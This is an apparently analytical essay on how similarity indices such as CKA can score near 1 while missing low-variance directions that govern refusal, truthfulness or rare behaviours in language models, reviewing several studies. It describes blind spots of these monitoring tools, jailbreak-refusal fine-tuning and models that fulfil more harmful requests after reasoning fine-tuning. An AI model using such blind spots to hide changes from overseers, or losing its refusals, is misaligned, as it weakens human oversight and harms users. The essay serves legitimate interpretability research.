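The simplest reference dataset used by Cloos and colleagues has six conditions and two dimensions, one for a monkey's choice and one for the strength of the motion it was watching. When they optimized synthetic data to match this dataset under angular Procrustes, the data captured the smaller component early, but under CKA the data captured it only at a much higher score. They then shrank the second component in steps. When the variances were equal, the synthetic data captured both components at about the same score under every index they tried. As the second component shrank, the data captured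 it later and later under CKA and linear regression, but still captured it under angular Procrustes. On the project page, Cloos and colleagues note that CKA can be near its maximum when the data have captured only the first component.

We can see why without an optimizer, because the formula for deleting a component also gives the highest CKA that any dataset can reach if its columns are uncorrelated with that component. Such a dataset can at best match the reference's table of inner products with the component removed. In toy network A, where the verdict had 10% of the variance, data with no trace of the verdict can reach 0.994 on CKA but only 0.795 on the angular Procrustes scale. Part of that gap comes from the difference in scales, since the CKA ceiling is 0.930 when converted to angular CKA.

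The real recordings came from five studies and covered prefrontal cortex, motor cortex, two stages of the visual system and an area that controls eye movements. The synthetic data generally captured high-variance components before low-variance ones, and at a given score they had captured more of the low-variance ones under angular Procrustes than under CKA. Cloos and colleagues then replaced the recordings with random numbers that had the same variance along each component. The components appeared at nearly the same scores, so the content of the recordings made almost no difference.

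### A high score without the task

In recordings that Siegel and colleagues published in 2015, monkeys watched coloured moving dots, and a cue indicated whether to judge the colour or the motion. Even as the CKA between the synthetic data and these recordings approached 1, a probe for the cue did worse on the synthetic data than on the recordings. Linear regression without regularization or cross-validation had the same problem.

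CKA equals 1 only when one dataset is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other, in which case a linear probe could do equally well on both. Any information about the cue that the synthetic data lacked therefore lowered CKA by less than the small gap between the score and 1.

The Siegel data have only 42 conditions, and Cloos and colleagues trained a separate probe at each moment, so each probe learned from about 34 examples. Lower accuracy on the synthetic data therefore means that the cue is harder to recover from few examples, but the synthetic data may still contain it. In some other datasets, the probe did better on the synthetic data than on the recordings. Cloos and colleagues suspected that optimization had removed noise, but deleting small components from the recordings raised accuracy only slightly, and they left the difference unexplained.

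The similarity score needed for good decoding also varied widely. The researchers looked for the score at which a probe's accuracy above chance reached 90% of that achieved on the recordings. An angular Procrustes score of about 0.5 was enough for the prefrontal recordings, but the Siegel data required more than 0.8. For the prefrontal recordings alone, the required score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the index. A fixed cutoff such as "0.9 is similar" therefore has no general meaning. When the same group compared trained recurrent networks with two of the recordings, the indices disagreed about which networks were most like the brain.

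### Does one high score guarantee another?

Cloos and colleagues tested how far two indices can disagree by setting a target score for each and adjusting one synthetic dataset to come as close as possible to both. They repeated this over a grid of targets to make an approximate map of which pairs of scores can occur together. On the Siegel data, a high angular Procrustes score implied a high CKA, but not vice versa.

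This agrees with the theorem by Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams about decoder outputs, which is also stronger in that direction. It suggests preferring Procrustes in practice, since a high Procrustes score seems to give the assurance of a high CKA and more.

This asymmetry doesn't always hold, and Cloos and colleagues claim it only for the dataset they show. Suppose a layer has 1,000 components of equal variance, and a copy of it has one extra component, uncorrelated with the rest, that holds 5% of the copy's variance. The angular Procrustes score is 0.86 (an NBS of 0.97), but CKA is only 0.52, again because CKA squares the variances. Few real layers have variance spread so evenly, but dominant images and massive activations have the same effect more strongly.

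Cloos and colleagues also warn that their results depend on the optimizer as well as the index. Gradient ascent first changes whatever raises the score fastest, which under CKA is the largest component. Another route to the same score might pick up small components sooner, so the score at which a component appears partly depends on the route. The map of possible pairs is also limited by the optimizer, since failing to reach a pair doesn't prove it impossible. The ceilings above are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the route.

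### Networks that compute features chosen in advance

Synthetic data optimized for a score are an extreme case, and training arguably doesn't produce networks this way. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks in the ordinary way but chose what the networks had to compute.

The basic network took binary inputs and had two outputs. One output gave the value of a single input, which is easy to compute. The other indicated whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even, which is hard because changing any one of the four changes the answer. The remaining inputs were noise. The two features were statistically independent, and the trained network got both right every time on held-out data. Both outputs were linear readouts of the same 64-neuron layer, so at that layer the two features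 played the same role in the network's computation.

Lampinen and colleagues predicted that layer's activations from each feature's value to measure how much of the variance the feature explains. For a yes-or-no feature, this is the variance between the mean activations of the two groups. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a perspective for neuroscientists, reports over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one.

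This small share still controlled the network's behaviour. Adding or subtracting the difference-in-means direction for the hard feature reversed the network's answer about that feature on every test input. Its answer about the easy feature stayed the same unless the change was very large. Reversing the answer took a smaller change for the hard feature than for the easy one, as expected if the hard feature's two groups lie closer together.

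Learning order explains part of the gap in variance between the easy and hard features. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, but that feature's variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was learning the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close.

The rest of the gap seems to come from the many ways of computing a hard feature. To tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on, for example, a network can check for "the first but not the second" or "the second but not the first", or it can combine "at least one" with "not both". These methods produce different activations, and some of the variance then reflects intermediate steps instead of the answer. Lampinen and colleagues therefore measured the variance explained by all 16 patterns of the four hard inputs. By this measure,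 the gap vanished when the hard feature was trained first but remained large when both features were trained together.

Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. Part of this gap may come from the proportions themselves, which were the same in the test data. If two groups' means lie a fixed distance apart, the variance between them is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of inputs with the feature. This product is 0.09 for the rare features and 0.25 for the common ones. The same formula applies to a behaviour that few comparison inputs trigger.

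Harder features tend to explain less variance than easier ones, but the architecture and the task can reverse this. Small Transformers that classified strings of letters mostly followed the pattern in their last layer, and features they reported earlier in the output also explained more variance. In residual image networks (ResNets), however, an object's shape explained more variance than its colour, although the networks learned colour first. Adding two irrelevant objects to each picture made colour explain more than shape. In the basic network with some optimizers, randomly silencing neurons during training (dropout) could make the hard feature explain slightly more variance than the easy one.

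### Effects on common analyses

The problem is easiest to see with principal component analysis (PCA). In one of the basic networks, keeping the top two components preserved perfect accuracy on the easy feature, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance unless at least four were kept. A plot of the first two components would suggest that the network only reports the easy feature. Adding more easy features moved the hard one to later components, from the third with one easy feature to the sixth with four.

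Regression has the same weakness because its usual score, $R^2$, is the fraction of total variance it explains. A model of the basic network that captured only the easy feature would score above 0.5, and adding the hard feature would raise the score by only about 0.05. Lampinen and colleagues point out a problem for neuroscience, where researchers often treat the accuracy with which one person's brain activity predicts another's as the best any model could achieve. If two brains compute the same hard feature in incompatible ways, a model could match that accuracy and still lack the feature.

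Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a close relative of CKA from neuroscience, lists the distance between every pair of inputs in each system and correlates the two lists. By this measure, a network that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature, and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. Networks trained on several hard features looked less similar to other networks trained on the same features than to networks that computed only easy ones. Changing the distance measure or using rank correlation gave similar results.

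These RSA results don't automatically apply to CKA. Cloos and colleagues found that common versions of RSA and CKA are mostly independent, meaning a high score on one needn't come with a high score on the other, though they become equivalent with the right centring. The lower bound in "The mathematics of the blind spot" gives a separate estimate for CKA. If the easy feature's direction has at least half the variance and the hard feature's has 5%, deleting the hard feature's direction leaves CKA at about 0.995 or higher, even though the network would have lost one of its two tasks.

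A feature's variance still affects what later learning will use, so it is relevant to an index. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the basic network's activations, with labels that both features predicted equally well. When the features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. Ignoring variance and counting all 64 of the layer's dimensions equally would also be a poor solution. The network has only two outputs, so at most two dimensions can affect its behaviour, and the index would mostly compare dimensions that have no effect.

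### Computing on encrypted data

In the basic network, a researcher who knows about the hard feature can still find it with a linear probe. Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show that this isn't always possible. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, producing an encrypted result that decrypts to the correct answer.

A scheme that van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010 works with whole numbers, and a toy version fits in a few lines. Choose a secret odd number $p$. To encrypt a bit $m$, pick a large random number $q$ and a small one $r$, and compute

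$$c = pq + 2r + m$$

Decryption divides $c$ by $p$ and reads an odd remainder as 1 and an even remainder as 0. With $p = 101$, the bit 1 might be encrypted as 3,744 and the bit 0 as 5,262. The sum of the encrypted numbers is 9,006, which leaves a remainder of 17. This decrypts to 1, which is correct because exactly one of the two bits was 1. Their product leaves a remainder of 70, which decrypts to 0, as it should when the bits aren't both 1. These two operations are enough to build any logical circuit, but the small random parts grow at each step, so a full scheme needs a way to limit them.

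A comparison of the encrypted numbers would reflect almost nothing except the random choice of $q$. Two machines with different secret keys could run the same program on the same inputs and have unrelated tables of inner products at every step. Reweighting large and small directions would not fix this, because without the key the bit cannot be read from any direction in the numbers.

This is far-fetched as a model of neural networks, and Lampinen and colleagues don't propose it as one. They note that such computation is too slow for many practical uses, which may hint at why real systems use simpler formats. But the example shows that a system can use information without representing it in a form an observer can see.

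### How likely is this in a trained network?

The constructed cases show that a network or dataset can have a CKA score close to 1 while lacking something that matters, because CKA weights directions by their squared variance. They don't show how often this happens in deployed models, which nobody selects for their CKA scores, or in language models, which learn far more than two features.

Training might prevent the worst cases. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every solution of a two-layer linear network and found that its hidden activations could take almost any form without changing the output. They also adjusted the hidden activations of a nonlinear network that classified handwritten digits until the activations together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing any predicted label on the training set. Robustness to noise in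 the weights rules out such solutions, but good generalization and robustness to noisy inputs do not. In the linear case, only the solutions with the smallest activations and output weights minimize the expected error under weight noise, and these solutions all have the same table of inner products, which the training data determine.

Those solutions turn out to suit CKA very well, as a short derivation from Braun and colleagues' formulas shows. Write the network's outputs on the training data, assumed centred, as a sum of independent patterns with singular values $n_1, n_2, \dots$ In the weight-robust solution, each layer supplies a factor of $\sqrt{n_k}$, so pattern $k$ has variance $n_k$ in the hidden layer and accounts for $n_k^2$ of the squared output. Deleting it from the hidden layer then gives, by the deletion formula,

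$$1 - \mathrm{CKA}^2 = \frac{n_k^2}{\sum_i n_i^2} = \text{fraction of the squared output lost}$$

In this idealized network, squaring the variances is exactly right if squared error is what matters. But a behaviour that appears on few inputs contributes little to squared error, however serious it is, and CKA would barely change if the network lost that behaviour.

Trained nonlinear networks can also differ greatly from this ideal. The two outputs in the basic network of Lampinen and colleagues were equally variable, so the formula would give them equal variance in the hidden layer, but their measured shares differed about tenfold. This doesn't contradict the theory, because a linear network can't compute the odd-or-even feature. However, the theory's reassurance may not apply to features that need nonlinear computation, which presumably include most of the interesting ones.

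In language models, how well the directions of greatest variance match those that most affect the output seems to vary by model family. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) compared these two sets of directions in six models. In the last layer of the GPT-2 models, a few directions held most of the variance and the two sets were misaligned. In the last layer of the Pythia and Qwen models, variance was spread widely and the two sets roughly coincided, although Qwen's variance was concentrated in a middle layer. All six models needed 70% to 90% of their last layer's dimensions, so even where variance and function roughly agree, much of what the model uses lies outside the few highest-variance directions.

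## Measurements in language models

The earlier examples show how CKA would respond if an important direction had a small share of the variance. In real language models, that share varies greatly with the inputs, and CKA can stay almost the same during training that clearly alters behaviour.

### Directions for refusal

Most research on refusal uses a difference-in-means direction, which is the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean on harmless ones, measured at one token near the end of each prompt. Arditi and colleagues popularized this direction in 2024, when they reported that a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests.

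In a later study, *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), then decomposed the resulting shift in its activations into directions. One dominant direction predicted whether the model would refuse, while smaller directions corresponded to features such as role-play and hypothetical framing. After supervised fine-tuning, a single direction accounted for nearly all the shift in each of the first ten layers, but around layer 20 the shift involved more directions.

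Those figures describe the change that fine-tuning made, not the variance of the activations. One of the study's baselines is more relevant to CKA because Pan and colleagues took its components directly from the trained model's activations. Even the best of these components failed to predict refusal, although the dataset was a balanced mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Refusal probably didn't align with any one of that model's large components, even on inputs chosen to elicit it.

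Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6, though several pairs were close to orthogonal. Strengthening any of the directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused, including on harmless prompts. The refusals differed mainly in style. Unrelated directions in 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so these directions clearly have something in common. Part of the overlap may come from the method, because most of the 11 directions were computed by subtracting the same mean for harmless prompts and therefore share any error in it.

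Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found that the direction for refusing harmful requests was nearly the same across tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single direction captured 79.7% of the set of directions from different tasks. This percentage measures how well the directions agree with each other, not their share of activation variance. The result is compatible with that of Joad and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict. Maskey and colleagues varied the task, whereas Joad and colleagues varied the reason for refusing and also found that safety-related directions clustered together.

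If refusal uses several directions, CKA is even less sensitive to the loss of refusal, as with the 150 tiny components in "The mathematics of the blind spot".

### Measured shares for truth

Figures for the share of activation variance along a refusal direction are hard to find, but Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) give such figures for a truth direction in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on nine sets of short statements, half true and half false, and recorded the activations at the full stop ending each statement. Their truth direction is the weight vector of a linear probe trained to tell true statements from false ones. At layer 25 of 32, they measured the share $v$ of variance along this direction and the share $m$ along the orthogonal direction with the most variance.

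The last column of the table gives the lower bound from "The mathematics of the blind spot", $\sqrt{1-v^2/N}$, for these shares. $N$ is the sum of the squared entries of the covariance matrix, and $v$ and $m$ are two of those entries in suitable coordinates, so $N$ is at least $v^2+m^2$.

| Statements | Truth direction | Largest orthogonal direction | Lowest possible CKA after deleting the truth direction |
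|---|---|---|---|
| A city is in a country | 17.01% | 29.25% | 0.86 |
| A city is not in a country | 13.62% | 8.51% | 0.53 |
| Two city facts joined by "and" | 29.30% | 18.46% | 0.53 |
| Counting, two cities | 3.28% | 11.63% | 0.96 |
| Counting, five cities | 1.12% | 42.63% | 0.9997 |
| Counting, six cities and two countries | 1.06% | 34.75% | 0.9995 |
| Arithmetic, one operation | 1.01% | 32.56% | 0.9995 |
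| Arithmetic, two operations | 0.67% | 35.95% | 0.9998 |
| Arithmetic, three operations | 0.49% | 28.17% | 0.9998 |

On arithmetic, deleting the truth direction would leave CKA at about 0.9995 or higher. The truth direction has 1.01% of the variance, well above the average of 0.024% for each of this layer's 4,096 dimensions. CKA is insensitive to it because another direction has 32 times as much variance, and CKA squares that ratio to about 1,000.

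Some of the low shares may simply mean that the model had no clear representation of truth on that task. For arithmetic with two or three operations and for counting over five or six cities, true and false statements were largely intermixed along the probe's direction. Arithmetic with one operation is a better example, since Poulis and colleagues found that the two groups were separable there. The probe trained on those sums could even sort the city facts in the first three rows, with an average AUROC of 0.96. (AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one.)

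Counting over two cities is another example. The probe's AUROC was close to 1, as it was for two facts joined by "and", but the truth direction's share of the variance was only a ninth as large. Losing that direction could therefore affect CKA very differently in the two cases.

The city facts are also the best evidence that safety-relevant directions don't always have low variance. For negated facts and joined facts, the truth direction had more variance than any direction orthogonal to it. If it is a principal component for the joined facts, no other component can have more than 18.46% of the variance, which puts an upper limit on $N$. Deleting the truth direction would then lower CKA to between 0.53 and 0.78, a drop that would be easy to notice.

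These shares may not carry over directly to refusal. A probe with penalized weights, like the ones in this study, tends to avoid directions in which the statements vary for other reasons, so a difference-in-means direction fitted to the same data would often have a larger share. Poulis and colleagues also didn't examine the model's own answers, so these directions may not affect what the model writes.

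### Behaviours that few inputs trigger

Half the statements in each set were false, and the statements within a set followed much the same template, so truth was one of relatively few differences between them. Most text isn't this balanced or uniform. For example, only a small fraction of a general sample of inputs would normally trigger a model's response to harmful requests.

Suppose a feature shifts the activations by a distance $d$ along some direction on a fraction $p$ of inputs, and has no effect on the rest. As with the rare features of Lampinen and colleagues, the variance it adds is proportional to $p(1-p)$:

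$$pd^2 - (pd)^2 = p(1-p)d^2$$

If a feature shifts the activations by a distance $d$ on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the variance it produces is $p(1-p)d^2$. This is $0.25d^2$ when $p = 1/2$ and about $0.001d^2$ when $p = 1/1000$. The variance is about 250 times smaller in the second case, and its square about 63,000 times smaller. The network is the same in both cases, and the feature shifts the activations just as far on any input that triggers it.

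If the feature's direction is a principal component with 10% of the variance on a balanced set of inputs, and $N$ is 0.2, deleting the direction lowers CKA to 0.975. If only one input in a thousand has the feature and nothing else changes, the same deletion leaves CKA at 0.9999996.

A rare feature can still have a large effect on CKA if it shifts activations far enough. The feature in this example would need a shift about 16 times as long to keep the variance it had in the balanced set. The dominant images and massive activations in "Harmless changes that move the score" are extreme examples. But there is no reason to expect every rare behaviour worth worrying about to shift activations that far.

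Small samples make the problem worse. CKA studies often use a few hundred inputs, and a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of missing a feature that occurs once in a thousand inputs. No similarity index can detect a difference that appears only on inputs missing from the sample. Switching from CKA to NBS would help with a small feature, provided the sample contains examples of it.

Including comparison inputs that trigger the behaviour can help, but only if the set also includes inputs that don't. The variance $p(1-p)d^2$ is greatest when half the inputs have the feature. If the model refuses every request in the set, or answers every one, the average difference between refusing and answering adds no variance.

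Maskey and colleagues also compared harmful requests that the model refused with harmless requests that it refused by mistake, such as a request to translate an alarming sentence. The harmful requests had more of their variance in the leading component, while the harmless ones needed many more components to reach 80% of the variance. The model refused every request in the harmful group, so that group's leading component can't simply be the difference between refusing and answering. It could reflect how strongly the model refused, or just as easily the topic or the wording of the instructions. The result therefore doesn't show that refusal dominates the variance when the inputs are harmful requests.

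Other measurements in the study suggest that refusal is a fairly minor source of variation when the prompts cover several tasks. Maskey and colleagues used silhouette scores, which run from −1 to 1 and are higher when groups are tight and well separated. Grouping the prompts by task gave a peak score of 0.45, at layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B. Grouping them by whether the model wrongly refused or answered, within each task, gave a peak of only 0.17. Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B showed the same pattern. These scores are what one would expect if the largest components mostly reflected the task, although a silhouette score doesn't measure a share of variance.

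Even the wording around an input can matter. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" and followed by "Answer:". For simple city facts, the truth directions under the two wordings were almost orthogonal in the early and middle layers. Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop barely changed the result, but removing "Answer" gave directions close to those for the bare statements. Researchers testing truthfulness therefore have to choose how to present the statements as well as which ones to use, because the presentation can change both the direction and its share of the variance.

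Choosing inputs also requires knowing what triggers the behaviour. This is easy for refusal, since many collections of harmful requests are public. It would be much harder for deception that occurs only in circumstances nobody has thought to test.

### Better mathematics at a CKA of 0.999

*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) measured CKA across two stages of training that both changed behaviour. The first was mid-training, which trained base models on about 27 billion more tokens of mathematics, code, science and general text, and the second was reinforcement learning (RL), which rewarded correct answers. The paper reports linear CKA at each layer for three models with about 8 billion parameters, using 200 inputs each from Wikipedia, general web text and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

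The table gives the lowest CKA at any layer on the GSM8K problems and the pass rate on 200 harder problems from MATH-500, which the team had kept out of the RL training set. Nemotron-H is a hybrid of a Transformer and a recurrent design called Mamba, and the other two models are ordinary Transformers.

| Model | Training stage | Lowest CKA between before and after | MATH-500 pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
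| Granite 3.3 | Mid-training | 0.63 | 16.9% → 75.5% |
| Granite 3.3 | RL | 0.9997 | 75.5% → 79.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | Mid-training | 0.78 | 2.6% → 43.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | RL | 0.9996 | 43.1% → 64.6% |
| Nemotron-H | Mid-training | 0.41 | 66.6% → 61.6% |
| Nemotron-H | RL | 0.9993 | 61.6% → 83.0% |

Nemotron-H shows the clearest mismatch between CKA and pass rate. Mid-training reduced CKA to 0.41 at one layer and lowered the pass rate by 5 points, whereas RL raised the pass rate by 21 points while CKA stayed at 0.9993 or above at every layer. Someone looking only at CKA would conclude that RL had hardly changed the model.

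Runwal and colleagues interpret the high scores as evidence that RL preserves the geometry that mid-training established. This is almost certainly true of the large components, since RL changed only about 5% of the weights by more than 1%, and the overall change to the weights was hundreds of times smaller than in mid-training. It is less certain for the smaller components. By the deletion formula, a layer with a participation ratio of 3 would still score 0.9993 after losing a component with 2.2% of its variance, which is more than twice the share that the truth direction had on one-operation arithmetic.

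The team averaged each layer's activations over all the tokens of an input before computing CKA, which may also have hidden some change. In a text of 100 tokens, averaging divides a shift at a single token by 100 and its variance by 10,000. It does not reduce patterns that run through the whole text, such as its topic, but it removes about 99% of the variance of token-to-token noise. A one-token feature's share of the variance therefore falls by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. This would be a serious problem for studying refusal, since Joad and colleagues read their SAE features (learned components of the activations) at the token just before the model's reply, where it commits to an answer.

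Averaging may also have introduced a large component unrelated to content. If the average includes a start token with massive activations, that token contributes its nearly constant vector divided by the number of tokens, which is more in short texts than in long ones. The largest component could then mostly reflect text length, which would make it similar in any two models. This effect can't fully explain the CKA results, because CKA fell a good deal during mid-training with the same averaging.

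The choice of inputs affected the mid-training scores too. In the last layer of Granite, CKA between the base and mid-trained models was about 0.63 on mathematics problems but 0.89 on Wikipedia and web text. In Llama, CKA was lower on web text (0.71) than on mathematics (0.78), so inputs related to the new skill don't always show the largest change. None of the three sources included harmful requests, so the scores near 1 don't show whether RL affected refusal.

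Runwal and colleagues also applied RL directly to the base models, without mid-training. The weights changed by about the same amount as in RL after mid-training, but the benchmark results were much worse. Although this result concerns weights rather than activations, it again shows that the size of a change inside a network is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. CKA scores for these runs would be a useful comparison. If they also stayed near 0.999, CKA would have failed to distinguish successful RL from largely unsuccessful RL.

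### Separate scores for harmful and harmless prompts

CKA can detect a safety-related change if researchers choose the inputs for that purpose. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models that became less safe after training on harmless reasoning examples. They fine-tuned the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen 2.5 Instruct on 10,000 worked solutions to mathematics, coding and general reasoning problems. The share of 300 harmful requests that the models fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the 7B model.

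They then compared each model before and after fine-tuning, computing CKA separately on the 300 harmful requests and on 300 harmless instructions. For each layer, they took the ratio

$$r = \frac{1-\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{harmful}}}{1-\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{harmless}}}$$

A ratio above 1 means the activations changed more on harmful requests than on harmless ones. The ratio was between 1.45 and 2.27 in layers 20 to 26 of the 36-layer 3B model, and between 1.25 and 1.50 in layers 15 to 19 of the 28-layer 7B model. At layer 20 of the 3B model, CKA was 0.920 on the harmful requests and 0.957 on the harmless ones. Many people would call both scores high, and either one alone would give little reason to suspect a safety problem.

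The rare-feature formula suggests one reason why harmful requests are more informative here. The original 3B model fulfilled 10% of them, so refusal varied within the set, with $p(1-p) = 0.09$. After fine-tuning, $p(1-p)$ was 0.16. A model rarely refuses ordinary harmless instructions, so refusal adds almost no variance on them before or after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues also recorded activations only at the last token of each prompt, which avoids diluting a change that occurs just before the reply.

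The ratio doesn't measure only safety-related change, though, because CKA distance depends on how widely the inputs vary as well as on how much the network changes. If harmful requests are more alike than harmless instructions, $N$ is smaller for them, and an identical change to the activations produces a larger distance. A ratio of 2 could then appear without any change specific to safety. The ratio is also unreliable when both distances are tiny. It reached 2.21 in some of the first 12 layers of the 3B model, where every distance was below 0.035, and Zhu and colleagues treat those values as noise.

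Low ratios are also hard to interpret. The ratio was between 0.70 and 0.91 in layers 21 to 27 of the 7B model, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign that general change outweighs safety-related change there. But the ratio could be low even if the safety-related change in those layers were just as large, if fine-tuning changed the response to harmless instructions even more.

There is some reason to suspect this. The same team computed a safety direction, which separates refusing from complying, and a reasoning direction, which separates correct solutions from wrong ones. In the 7B model, the two directions became more opposed towards the end of the network. After correcting for the uneven spread of the activations, the team found a cosine between them of −0.21 at layer 19 and −0.75 at layer 26, so the conflict between reasoning and safety was strongest in layers where the CKA ratio was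 below 1.

One probe's results also cast doubt on the idea that the safety-related change was confined to the few layers with a high CKA ratio. Before fine-tuning, this probe could predict from some layers of each model whether the model would refuse a request. Afterwards, it did no better at any layer than always guessing the more common outcome. A second probe could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones with an accuracy of 0.98, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still recognized harm but no longer acted on it.

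Zhu and colleagues tested whether those layers were the ones that mattered by repeating the fine-tuning with a penalty for moving activations along the safety direction. They first applied the penalty only in the layers where the CKA ratio peaked. This was enough in the 7B model, which fulfilled 11.3% of the harmful requests, slightly fewer than before any fine-tuning. In the 3B model, the penalty almost eliminated the shift in layers 20 to 26, but safety didn't recover, and the activations still moved along the safety direction in later layers. The share of fulfilled requests returned to 10.0% only when the penalty covered layers 19 to 32.

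The layers with the greatest relative change in CKA were a useful starting point, but protecting them did not preserve the behaviour in one of the two models. Two models are too few to show how often this happens. The team looked for the same loss of safety in a 14B version of Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 3 3B, but none became less safe while preserving its reasoning, as their criterion required. These models could serve as controls for the CKA ratio. If the ratio also rose well above 1 in a model that became no less safe, it would be measuring a difference between the two sets of prompts, or a harmless change in how the model processes them.

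## Whether other measures do better

CKA misses low-variance directions because it squares their variance. Several other indices give these directions more weight, but they do so for all of them, including those that contain only noise.

### Four weightings of the same layer

Suppose two networks each have 500 directions in some layer. Ten of these hold all the useful content and match perfectly across the networks. The other 490 hold noise that is unrelated between the networks. Each useful direction has 49 times the variance of a noise direction, so the ten useful directions together have half the total variance.

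*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) points out that CKA closely resembles CCA with extra terms for the variances. In this example, all that separates the indices is the weight $w$ that a useful direction gets relative to a noise direction. With unlimited data, unrelated directions have a correlation of exactly zero, and every score is

$$\frac{10w}{10w + 490}$$

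| Index | A direction's weight grows with | $w$ | Score | Fall in score if one shared small direction is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | variance squared | 2,401 | 0.98 | 0.00004 |
| NBS | variance | 49 | 0.50 | 0.0010 |
| PWCCA | standard deviation | 7 | 0.125 | 0.0018 |
| Mean CCA | nothing (all equal) | 1 | 0.02 | 0.0020 |

(The PWCCA row assumes that every direction is spread over the neurons to the same degree.)

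Mean CCA is 0.02 even though all the useful content matches. CKA gives a sensible score only because the useful directions happen to have high variance. If those directions had the same variance as the noise, $w$ would be 1 for every index and all four scores would be 0.02.

The last column covers a variant in which the networks also share one of the 490 small directions, and refusal depends on that direction. If noise replaces it in one network, mean CCA falls 49 times as far as CKA does, but still by only 0.002.

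Mean CCA is harder to interpret on real data, which are limited. With 5,000 inputs, CCA picks up chance correlations among the noise directions. If the noise is Gaussian, these raise the score from 0.02 to about 0.28, while two networks with nothing in common would score about 0.27.

CCA also reacts to noise within a single network. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) explains that CCA is invariant to invertible linear maps because it rescales the activations before comparing them. This rescaling amplifies noise in the lowest-variance directions. Suppose a direction has a hundred-millionth of the variance of the largest one, and we add noise with the same variance as that small direction. The correlation along it drops from 1 to 0.71, while CKA doesn't change. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* warns of this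 sensitivity when a layer's largest and smallest singular values are far apart, as they must be in a layer with massive activations.

To remove noise, Raghu and colleagues' method, SVCCA, drops the small principal components and then computes mean CCA on the rest. In the version that Klabunde and colleagues describe in the ReSi benchmark, the usual cutoff is 1% of the variance. SVCCA therefore ignores the directions below the cutoff entirely, whereas CKA gives them little weight. In the earlier example with 150 tiny components, deleting all of them would leave SVCCA at exactly 1, because it discards them before comparing the representations.

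PWCCA is a gentler version of the same idea, and Ding and colleagues found that it performed far better than plain mean CCA. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) credits PWCCA with downweighting "noisy, low-variance components", as if low-variance components were always noisy. In GPT-2 they clearly aren't, given the effect on its perplexity when Salfati removed a thousandth of the variance.

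Another compromise is GULP, which compares the predictions of penalized linear regressions fitted to each network. According to the formula in ReSi, a direction with variance $L$ gets the weight $L/(L+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. Directions with variance well above $\lambda$ count almost equally, and those with variance well below it hardly count. The shape of this weighting is sensible, but the user has to choose $\lambda$, and the right choice depends on how little variance the important directions have.

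### Dilution

Deleting one direction from a layer of 4,096 neurons lowers one canonical correlation from 1 to 0 and leaves the other 4,095 at 1, so mean CCA falls by 1/4,096, or about 0.00024. The drop is the same for any direction, regardless of its variance or how much the network's behaviour depends on it.

Equal weighting, as in mean CCA, makes an index less sensitive to many of the directions people care about. Poulis and colleagues measured a truth direction on one-operation arithmetic that had about 1% of the variance in a layer of this width. Deleting it could lower NBS by as much as 0.005 and CKA by as much as 0.0005, both more than the fall in mean CCA. Equal weighting helps only with directions that have a very small share of the variance.

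Changing the weighting does not solve this problem unless we know which direction matters. If an index is an average over directions, its weights sum to 1, so at most 20 directions can have a weight of 5% or more. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, at least 4,076 directions must each have a weight below 5%.

GULP's squared distance is a sum rather than an average, so it grows by 2 when noise replaces a shared direction with variance well above $\lambda$, however wide the layer is. But the sum also includes every other difference between the two networks. In the 500-direction example, with $\lambda$ far below the variance of the noise, the squared distance rises only from 978 to 980 when the networks lose the direction that refusal depends on. The worst canonical correlation doesn't average either, but it would be zero both before and after the loss because the noise directions never matched.

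Even a fall of 0.00024 could be meaningful when comparing a model with an altered copy of itself, but between separately trained networks it would be too small to distinguish from the variation caused by different random seeds.

### Which inputs lie close together

Neighbour-based measures don't weight directions. The simplest finds each input's $k$ nearest neighbours in each network, divides the number of neighbours in both lists by the number in at least one (the Jaccard similarity), and averages over inputs.

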